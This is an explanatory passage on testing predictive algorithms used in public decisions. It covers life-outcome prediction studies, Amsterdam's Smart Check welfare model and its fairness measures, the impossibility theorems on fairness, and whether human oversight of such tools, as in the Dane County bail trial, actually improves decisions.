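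Judges may also have had good reasons for decisions that look like mistakes. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) returned to the New York data with a method by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, which tests whether accurate predictions of risk could explain judges' decisions, allowing for their own preferences and some information that isn't in the records. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that Rambachan studied 758,027 decisions and found that those of at least 32 per cent of the city's judges could not be explained this way. So there is still a case for some improvement after making these allowances, though this doesn't establish how much a particular program would improve on the judges. Statisticians are still refining the methods. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, welcomed a new set of them and noted the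 basic difficulty that the data come from the system people want to improve.

A welfare office has an easier solution than a court, because it can investigate a random sample of applications without putting anyone at risk. The sample has to be fairly large. If 3 per cent of applications contain errors, 500 random checks would find only about 15 of them, and the office would need over 3,000 checks to find 100.

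### The Fragile Families Challenge

Even a clean test can mislead if the baseline is weak. The best-known evidence comes from a competition that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran in 2017 and described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a study of American families, many of them with unmarried parents, who had a child around 2000. Competitors received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off. They saw these outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers kept the rest to score the entries.

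The organisers measured accuracy with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average for everyone. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. Among 160 teams, the best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports a best score of only 0.03 for layoffs. If guessing the average typically misses a child's grades by 0.70 points, a model with an R² of 0.2 still misses by about 0.63.

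The organisers also had an expert choose four variables for a simple regression. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. This model did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that the choice of technique was not the main problem.

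This test used one dataset, six outcomes and the technology of 2017, so it was reasonable to hope that more data and newer methods would do better. Two studies from 2026 tested whether they do. Salganik is an author of both, so a result from an unconnected group would be useful additional evidence.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used data on the same families to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. They compared the best model for each outcome with a regression on a single, automatically selected variable, and the median gain was 0.01. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the single-variable regression did better.

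Some outcomes were much more predictable, including household income (0.53) and the teenager's height (0.62). The height result also shows that a weak baseline can make a complex model look better than it is. The simple model first used only the child's sex, the variable chosen by the program, and had an R² of 0.33, so the complex model appeared to add a lot. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height for age at nine, the simple model also reached 0.62.

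The other study had far more data. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) ran a competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One part used government registers covering about 6 million people, 15 per cent of whom had a child in that period. The best model in that part identified 64 per cent of those who had a child and 91 per cent of those who did not. Of the people it predicted would have a child, 55 per cent did. A fine-tuned large language model and a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) trained on people's life histories both did slightly worse than an established method based on decision trees. Increasing the data beyond about 100,000 people hardly improved the predictions.

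The other part used a survey with a training set of fewer than 1,000 people. Sivak and colleagues scored the models with F1, an average of precision and sensitivity that is low if either one is low. The best survey model scored 0.76, while a simple model using facts such as age, education and partnership status scored 0.25. But a model that used only people's answers about whether and when they intended to have children scored 0.64, and most of the entries failed to beat it. A vendor could describe the winning model as about three times as good as the baseline or as 19 per cent better, depending on which baseline it mentioned.

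Chance explains part of the remaining error. Sivak and colleagues simulated the randomness of conception and pregnancy and found that even a model with all the relevant facts would reach an F1 of only about 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey. That range is still above 0.76, so better data or methods may help. One recent attempt, *LifeSentence* (2026), adapts a language model to life histories, a kind of method that Cantrell and colleagues did not test.

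These results make it unreasonable to assume that a complex model beats a short checklist, but they don't prove that a model for welfare applications will fail. Cantrell and colleagues were predicting six years ahead, while social services often look only weeks or months ahead, and an error in an application already exists when the application is checked.

### A better model or more staff

A model can beat its baseline and still be a poor use of money. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared improving predictions with increasing capacity, meaning the share of people an office has the staff to interview. Using records of 274,515 German jobseekers, they tried to identify those who would be out of work for more than a year, about 15 per cent of cases. Their model had an R² of 0.15, which is typical for this kind of task.

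Their results imply that, in an office with 10,000 new jobseekers, about 1,500 would be out of work for over a year. If the office interviewed the 1,000 people the model rates most at risk, it would reach about 420 of those 1,500 (28 per cent). If it interviewed 2,500, it would reach about 840 (56 per cent). It would have to interview about 4,000 to reach three quarters of them. An office that can interview only 1,000 people could not reach more than 1,000 of the 1,500, even with a perfect model.

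To compare the two options, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues divide the gain from a given increase in capacity by the gain from a given improvement in the model. If 500 more interviews would reach 150 more people and a better model would reach 100 more, the ratio is 1.5. The office should then hire staff unless the extra interviews cost more than 1.5 times as much as the better model.

In the paper's mathematical model, better prediction matters most when the current model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Most real systems fall in between, where a small increase in the share of jobseekers an office can interview usually achieves more than an equal increase in R², the share of variation explained. The German data mostly supported this. Equal increases are hard to compare, though, since going from 10 to 20 per cent of jobseekers means doubling the interviews, while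 raising R² from 0.15 to 0.25 may be impossible at any price. The comparison becomes useful only once an office includes its own costs.

A small decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found 1 to 8 per cent fewer of the high-risk jobseekers than the complex model. An office could close that gap with some extra interviews, and caseworkers could understand the tree.

The calculation assumes that a false positive does no harm, which is fair when the office is offering help but not when it is investigating people. If the welfare office with the invented model doubled its capacity and went further down the list, it would catch some of the 30 errors it had missed, but almost all the additional people it investigated would be innocent.

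### After a good result

Suppose an office tests a model itself on recent applications, using files as they stood at the time and a random sample of investigations, and the model beats a serious baseline. The office can then reasonably expect the model to pick out errors better than its present method, as long as applicants and rules stay much the same. This is enough to justify a shadow run, in which the model scores new applications but nobody acts on the scores. A shadow run prevents most forms of leakage, because the outcomes aren't known when the model scores the applications. It also lets the office see whether accuracy falls as conditions change.

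Old files can't show how caseworkers will react to a score, or whether an investigation serves the office and the family better than a phone call would. Overall figures can also hide large differences between groups. A specificity of 90 per cent could mean 95 per cent for four fifths of applicants and 70 per cent for the rest.

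## Testing for unequal treatment, with Amsterdam's welfare model as the example

An office can find differences like these only by counting a model's errors separately for each group. Amsterdam did this for Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications, before the scores affected anyone. The city also gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on its own records, so outsiders know far more about Smart Check than about most systems of its kind.

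Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers then read every application and sent the doubtful ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find real problems in a larger share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Applicants who receive too much have to pay it back, and keeping people out of debt was the main aim, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam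 Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

Amsterdam was cautious because of the childcare benefits affair, in which the national government used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over it in 2021.

### How the model scored an application

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a contribution for each input and adds them up. An official can therefore see how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered the score. The model had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. It labelled applications that scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy".

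*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes the next steps. One employee checked whether the application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. The city concluded that there was no automated decision-making. That is fair for the decision on the benefit, but the choice of whom to investigate came much closer to being automated, because the employee who made it started from the model's label.

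The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can stand in for them. This doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If recent migrants tend to move between short lets, for example, a model that treats having had many addresses as a warning sign will give them higher scores, even without data on where anyone was born.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as worth investigating or not. The city admitted that staff could interpret this label in different ways. The training data was also quite unlike the people the model would later score. More than half of the past cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people on benefits.

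### Four ways to compare two groups

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. For 1,000 people in each group, they work out roughly like this:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, but not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
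| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

Anyone who wants to know whether the model treated the groups equally can divide these numbers in several ways. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged people, out of everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
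| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positives as a share of the group | Wrongly flagged people, out of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model looks unfair to Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate and unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the other three measures. There is an argument for using each of the four.

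When a model flags the same share of each group, neither group gets more attention from investigators. But this measure doesn't show whether the flags are right. If one group makes more mistakes, a city can equalise the shares only by missing more of that group's mistakes or by investigating more people in the other group.

When false discovery rates are equal, a flag is equally likely to be wrong whichever group the applicant belongs to. An investigator who knew that flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often would have a reason to take them less seriously. The false positive rate is closer to how an honest applicant might see the matter, because it measures the chance of being flagged when nothing is wrong with the application. In these figures, that chance was 44 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 per cent for Dutch applicants.

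Amsterdam chose to equalise false positives as a share of each group because its officials wanted to spread the burden of being investigated without cause evenly. They thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. Their measure is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because an office only has to investigate the people the model flags. For a false positive rate, it would also need to know how many of the unflagged applications were fine.

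However, the measure can look equal while honest applicants in each group face different risks of being flagged. In the test figures, about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 140 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, the city would have called it fair. Yet an honest Dutch applicant would have had a 26 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 35 per cent for an honest non-Dutch applicant.

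The choice of measure matters much less when a model scores ordinary applications, because few of those deserve investigation. If 5 per cent of one group's applications and 8 per cent of the other's deserved investigation, equal shares of false positives would produce false positive rates only about 3 per cent apart. The city's choice was therefore more defensible for live use than for the test data, where the city first had to apply it.

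### Why a model can't be equal on every measure

The conflict between these measures became well known through COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined records of 6,150 defendants and showed that both sides were correct. In those records, 51 per cent of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of white defendants. With that difference, a program whose high-risk ratings are right about equally often for both groups is bound to produce some imbalance of the kind ProPublica found.

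Her argument rests on one equation. In the terms used here, it is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate, FDR the false discovery rate, p the base rate, and TPR the true positive rate, also called sensitivity. The equation follows from counting. Among 1,000 people there are 1,000 × p true cases, and the model flags a share TPR of them. For every true case it flags, it also flags FDR/(1 − FDR) people wrongly. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the 1,000 × (1 − p) people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate.

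The Amsterdam figures imply base rates of about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. Rates this high suggest that the figures come from past investigations, where more than half of the cases were investigation-worthy. The model caught about 44 per cent of the true cases among Dutch applicants and 59 per cent among non-Dutch applicants. Putting these numbers into the equation gives the published false positive rates:

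- Dutch: 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26
- Non-Dutch: 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44

Suppose a better-balanced model caught half of the true cases in each group, and 36 per cent of its flags were wrong in each. Because the base rates would still differ, the false positive rate would be about 25 per cent for Dutch applicants and 42 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. No adjustment can remove that gap while the other two rates stay equal across the groups.

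Chouldechova's result is that if two groups have different base rates, a model with the same false discovery rate in both cannot also have the same false positive rate and catch the same share of true cases in both. The equation allows an exception for a model that never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is zero whatever the base rate. (A model that catches no true cases at all also escapes, but nobody would want one.)

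Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 0.7, 70 per cent are true cases.
- Balance for the negative class: people who are not true cases get the same average score in both groups.
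- Balance for the positive class: people who are true cases get the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have the same base rate or the available facts allow perfect prediction. Even nearly meeting all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies whether caseworkers or software produce the scores.

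In the Amsterdam figures, even a model that predicted perfectly would fail a test that required it to flag equal shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It would flag 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants.

Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorems when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The theorems rule out equality on all the measures at once, but a model can still improve on several together. If the better-balanced model's false discovery rate fell from 36 to 10 per cent in both groups, for example, the false positive rates would fall to about 5 and 8 per cent. An honest non-Dutch applicant would still be about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as an honest Dutch one, but far fewer honest people in either group would be flagged.

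#### Where the base rates came from

The theorems take the base rates as given, but the 60 per cent rate describes only the non-Dutch applicants whom caseworkers chose to investigate. Suppose Dutch and non-Dutch people make mistakes equally often, and investigators find 47 problem cases in each group. If caseworkers also sent them 53 problem-free cases from Dutch applicants but only 31 from non-Dutch applicants, the records would show base rates of 47 and 60 per cent. A model trained on those records could learn to treat traits more common among non-Dutch applicants as signs of a problem.

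Something like this may have happened in Amsterdam, because the city later found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It is also possible that caseworkers did the opposite when they wrote the labels, and judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly. If investigators had judged a random sample of applications without seeing the applicants' nationality, the city could have learned how much of the gap was real.

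### The shadow run and the repair

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was a shadow run, except that the applications were already between one and thirteen months old.

On the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch people, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

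The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which public bodies rarely do, to get a baseline for bias. The caseworkers had the opposite pattern, with more false positives among women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The team then tried to repair the model by reweighting, which means making some training cases count for more than others. Suppose the training data contain 500 people with a Western nationality and 500 with a non-Western one, and investigators found problems with 200 of the Western cases and 300 of the non-Western ones. The developers could use these weights:

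| | Problem found | No problem found |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 200 cases, each counted as 1.25 | 300 cases, each counted as 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 300 cases, each counted as 0.83 | 200 cases, each counted as 1.25 |

After weighting, each group contributes the equivalent of 250 cases with a problem and 250 without. A trait that is merely more common among non-Western applicants, such as having many addresses, then looks less like a sign of a problem. These numbers are invented, but the city moved its weights in the same directions.

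The repair worked by the city's measure, as the share of false positives was now almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

Other gaps remained or grew. The city had not tried to correct the bias against men. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially, as expected from the equation. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. The city hadn't noticed this because it had not compared parents with other applicants.

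Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, warned officials that equality between large groups can also hide inequality within them. Suppose there are four equally sized groups, and the model wrongly flags 10 per cent of Western men, 20 per cent of Western women, 20 per cent of non-Western men and 10 per cent of non-Western women. It then wrongly flags 15 per cent of both men and women, and 15 per cent of both Western and non-Western applicants, so neither comparison would reveal the differences. A city can test the smaller groups as well, but each further division leaves fewer people in each group and makes the results less reliable.

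The city also seems to have judged the reweighted model by the same applications that had revealed the bias. If so, the reweighting may have partly fitted chance patterns in that year's applications. A second shadow run on applications from late 2022 would have reduced this risk without affecting anyone.

### The live pilot

The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023. Openresearch.amsterdam, a site for research connected with the city, dates it from April to August. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, perhaps because the model began scoring live applications after the project officially started. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

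According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations, though the city had wanted fewer, and the chance that an investigation would find a real problem hardly changed. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model biased and ineffective.

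The city's final evaluation was more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the evaluation could not determine whether the model discriminated.

The two accounts of accuracy may differ partly because they refer to different numbers. One of the pilot's goals was to reduce the proportion of false positives. If caseworkers had flagged 100 people and been wrong about 55, and the model flagged 130 and was wrong about 70, the proportion would have fallen slightly, from 55 to 54 per cent, while 15 more people faced a needless investigation. An evaluator could call that an improvement and a journalist could call it a failure, though the journalist's description seems closer to the truth for the people under investigation.

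The accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, women would be 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. But even if the model treated men and women alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, almost one time in five. The real numbers may have been more or less clear-cut, but a 22 per cent gap and an "inconclusive" analysis can both be accurate descriptions of the same pilot.

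It is also unclear whether the pilot included a proper baseline. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' description of its methods, the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If that is right, the city could compare the pilot only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period.

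No one has established why the bias reversed. The excess of investigations probably arose because the threshold was chosen on data in which more than half of the cases were real problems, and such a threshold tends to flag too many people when real problems are few. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess by raising the threshold from 0.56, but that would not necessarily have removed the difference between groups.

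Lighthouse Reports' analysis has limits too. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists wrote the tests, and city officials ran them and sent back totals. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. But the city could not recreate its original division between training and test cases, and some of its new results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain.

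### The advice to stop

In late 2021, the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other citizens. In March 2022, about a year before the pilot started, the council advised the city to stop. It objected that using an applicant's age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, and that the public lacked insight into the city's algorithms and democratic control over them. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

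The city removed age and some other inputs but continued with the project, which its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because its members felt so strongly about the benefit system. He may have been right that no redesign would have persuaded them. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients' views that uses Smart Check as an example. It reports that even a right of appeal would only slightly increase recipients' trust in AI. But the council's objection that the scheme was disproportionate did not depend on feelings. A better model would not have answered it, because the city needed to show that the expected benefit was worth the intrusion.

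Amsterdam's elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, thought the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide. By then the city had also claimed in its register entry that the model could judge better than a staff member which applications deserved investigation, and that it treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. These claims were predictions from earlier tests, but the entry still presented them as advantages in September 2025, two years after the pilot ended.

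In early November 2023, de Zwart, by then also a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that the algorithm carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful or necessary enough to justify that risk. De Zwart had opposed the project since February, so he was not neutral. Still, the city could have answered his second argument with good results, but the pilot hadn't produced any that were clear enough.

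Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs (a member of the city's executive), stopped the pilot. The city could not meet its own condition of preventing unintended discrimination with certainty. On 17 April 2024 the city council agreed with his decision, after a technical session on the model and the results.

### A failed system or a successful check

Smart Check failed as a system because it had to be both fairer than caseworkers and better at finding errors, and the pilot did not convincingly show either. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but cautioned that it had not kept exact accounts. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff to contact residents in person.

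The project did better as a check, because the shadow run found a serious bias before it harmed anyone and the pilot found that the repair had not held. Groot Wassink then stopped the project despite the money already spent and the team's wish to continue. Officials who had approved a system and defended it in public could easily have read an "inconclusive" result as permission to go on. The city instead treated it as a failure to prove the claim, which rightly put the burden of proof on those making the claim.

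No pilot can meet the standard of "with certainty", because a gap between groups could always be too small to detect. The city could have made the check stronger by setting a limit in advance, for example that no group's share of false positives may be more than 20 per cent above another's, and working out how many applications it needed to test that. With false positive shares of around 10 per cent, it would have needed roughly 7,000 applications, about 5,400 more than it had, for a good chance of detecting a gap of the size reported between women and men. At the pilot's pace, collecting the extra applications would have taken about ten months if the pilot ran from June to August, or seventeen if it ran from April.

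De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, so his request was not unreasonable on statistical grounds. But each refinement would have produced a new model that needed fresh evidence, and its errors would have affected applicants in the meantime. A longer shadow run could have provided the same evidence without exposing applicants to those errors, provided investigators had time to re-examine the flagged files.

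After stopping the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said going back was also a decision, though it didn't feel like one. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said her group had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs and the paperwork that benefit recipients face. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply for them.

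The theorems also apply to caseworkers' decisions, which the city could test every year with the same four measures. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but, by mid-2025, had postponed it several times.

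## Whether human oversight works

Amsterdam had an employee look at each Smart Check flag before anyone opened an investigation, and many governments offer a similar assurance that a person remains in control. An agency's permission to use a system often depends on that assurance. This is a claim about how people behave at work, so an agency can test it.

How often officials overrule a model is a poor measure of whether their oversight works. Suppose a model flags 100 applications, 20 of them wrongly, and a caseworker overrules 20 of the flags. If 15 of those 20 flags were wrong, she corrects 15 mistakes and adds 5 by overruling correct flags, so the total falls from 20 to 10. If she picks the 20 at random, only about 4 of them will be wrong, and the total rises to about 32. She reduces the number of mistakes only if more than half of her overrides are correct.

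### What the policies ask of people

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found three approaches to human oversight.

| Approach | Policies | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions in important matters | An agency can avoid the rule by having someone approve every result without looking |
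| Stress that officials keep their discretion | 14 | The foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment emphasises that judges need not follow it | Officials often use their discretion badly |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State requires meaningful review of important decisions that involve facial recognition | None of the policies defines "meaningful" |

Ten of the 14 policies in the middle row concern American risk tools for courts and child welfare, which Green included because they were controversial. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how common each approach is worldwide.

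The policies that call for meaningful input suggest that the official must have the authority to disagree with the system (which Australia's aged-care assessors lacked), understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. Green thinks the authority to disagree often fails to improve decisions and the other two requirements are very hard to meet.

One reason human oversight can fail is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine and check less carefully. People miss problems that the machine didn't flag, and follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In some experiments, explaining the machine's recommendations led people to trust wrong ones more.

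American judges often have the opposite problem. In several places they have regularly overruled advice to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and they have often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green considers these overrides harmful. The racial gap is good evidence for that, but the higher detention rate is weaker evidence because a judge may know something the score leaves out. But Green also mentions a study in which staff at the Allegheny child welfare hotline overrode many of their tool's errors.

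Officials can also be blamed for a system they didn't choose. After Detroit police arrested a black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The investigators had been careless, but the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. He and the companies had more control than the investigators over whether the police used it.

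### How oversight can protect a bad system

A rule requiring human oversight may do harm if the oversight doesn't work, because the rule reassures people who would otherwise have objected to the system. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS risk scores in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias but allowed the scores as long as judges used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can't improve sentences without changing some of them, and if it does change them, the court can't reassure people that the sentences would have been the same without it.

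Green concludes that an agency that wouldn't trust a system without regular overrides should fix it or stop using it. He would also make agencies justify a system publicly and get approval before adopting it. His conclusion is persuasive where nobody has shown that the overrides help, but seems too strict as a general rule. Hospitals let junior doctors treat patients under supervision but not alone. Such an arrangement depends on the supervision catching mistakes, and an agency has to measure whether it does so with its own staff and system.

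### A trial in Dane County

The most direct way to measure whether human oversight works is a randomised trial, in which chance determines whether an official sees the machine's advice on a case. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran one with the Public Safety Assessment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024), the county's Community Justice Council explained that a practice can have unexpected results if nobody tests it locally.

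Soon after an arrest, a court commissioner (the researchers say "judge") chooses mainly between a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. The tool uses the defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation.

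In the experiment reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), staff calculated the score for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, and prosecutors didn't know which one was next, so they couldn't steer a case into either group. In both groups, the judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

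The detailed analyses use interim data on 1,891 people, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, out of 943 cases without the score and 948 with it. The figures for new crimes, converted to 1,000 cases in each group, are as follows:

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 524 | 531 |
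| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. One is to give a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, which the table shows directly. The other is to require cash from someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. Nobody can observe what that person would have done, which is the selective labels problem again.

Randomisation avoids this problem for a comparison of the two groups, because both should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. When the judge had the score, he gave signature bonds to 7 more of these people per 1,000 cases, so he must have required cash from about 7 fewer of them. Adding the 11 fewer mistakes of the first kind gives about 18 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about six times in ten. *Does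 AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used slightly updated data and a more refined version of this method, and also found no significant improvement.

#### The score by itself

A judge decided every case in the trial, but the researchers could still learn how the tool would have done on its own from the cases where its recommendation differed from the judge's decision. In the group without the printout, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and required cash from 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond.

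The outcomes for the 195 are on record. If, for example, 15 of them committed a violent crime, the judge was right about 180 people and the tool about 15, so the judge is 165 ahead. Nobody knows what the 89 would have done on a signature bond. But even if the tool was right about all 89 and none would have committed a violent crime, the judge would still be 76 ahead. A more common outcome can leave it unclear who did better. If 75 of the 195 missed a court date, the judge would be only 45 ahead, and the 89 unknown cases could reverse that lead. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated ranges in this way and narrowed them by using both halves of the trial.

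The researchers found that the tool alone would have required cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did, for all three risks. The tool's overall error rate was clearly higher than the judge's for violent crime, and less clearly so for the other two risks. The result for violent crime is partly due to its low base rate of about 5 per cent, which means that almost any cash bail counts as needless.

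Comparing the judge with the tool therefore requires stating how bad each kind of mistake is. In the 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the judge did better on violent crime if a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as failing to require cash from someone who commits a violent crime. If it is only a tenth as bad, the results are inconclusive. The tool did not clearly do better than the judge at any weighting they tried.

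They also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide. It was harsher than the judge too. This is a weak test of what newer models could do, and Llama 3 didn't have the police officer's account.

These results are more favourable to human oversight than Green's survey might suggest. The Dane County judge disagreed with the tool in about 30 per cent of cases without the printout and 24 per cent with it, so he wasn't just approving its recommendations. He also required cash unnecessarily in fewer cases than the tool would have. His decisions were better than the tool's would have been, but having the printout did not noticeably improve them.

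#### The final results

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the completed trial. The score changed decisions. Among people whom the tool rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58 per cent when the commissioner didn't. Yet 28 per cent of defendants in the group with the score committed a new crime, compared with 27 per cent in the group without it, a difference that chance easily explains. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

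Danser and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The tool may not have been good at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail itself may also have had little effect. The researchers estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants, or about 50 in 1,000. If the score had helped commissioners require bail from ten more of those 50, the number of defendants committing a crime might have fallen from 270 to 260, a change too small for a trial of this size to detect reliably.

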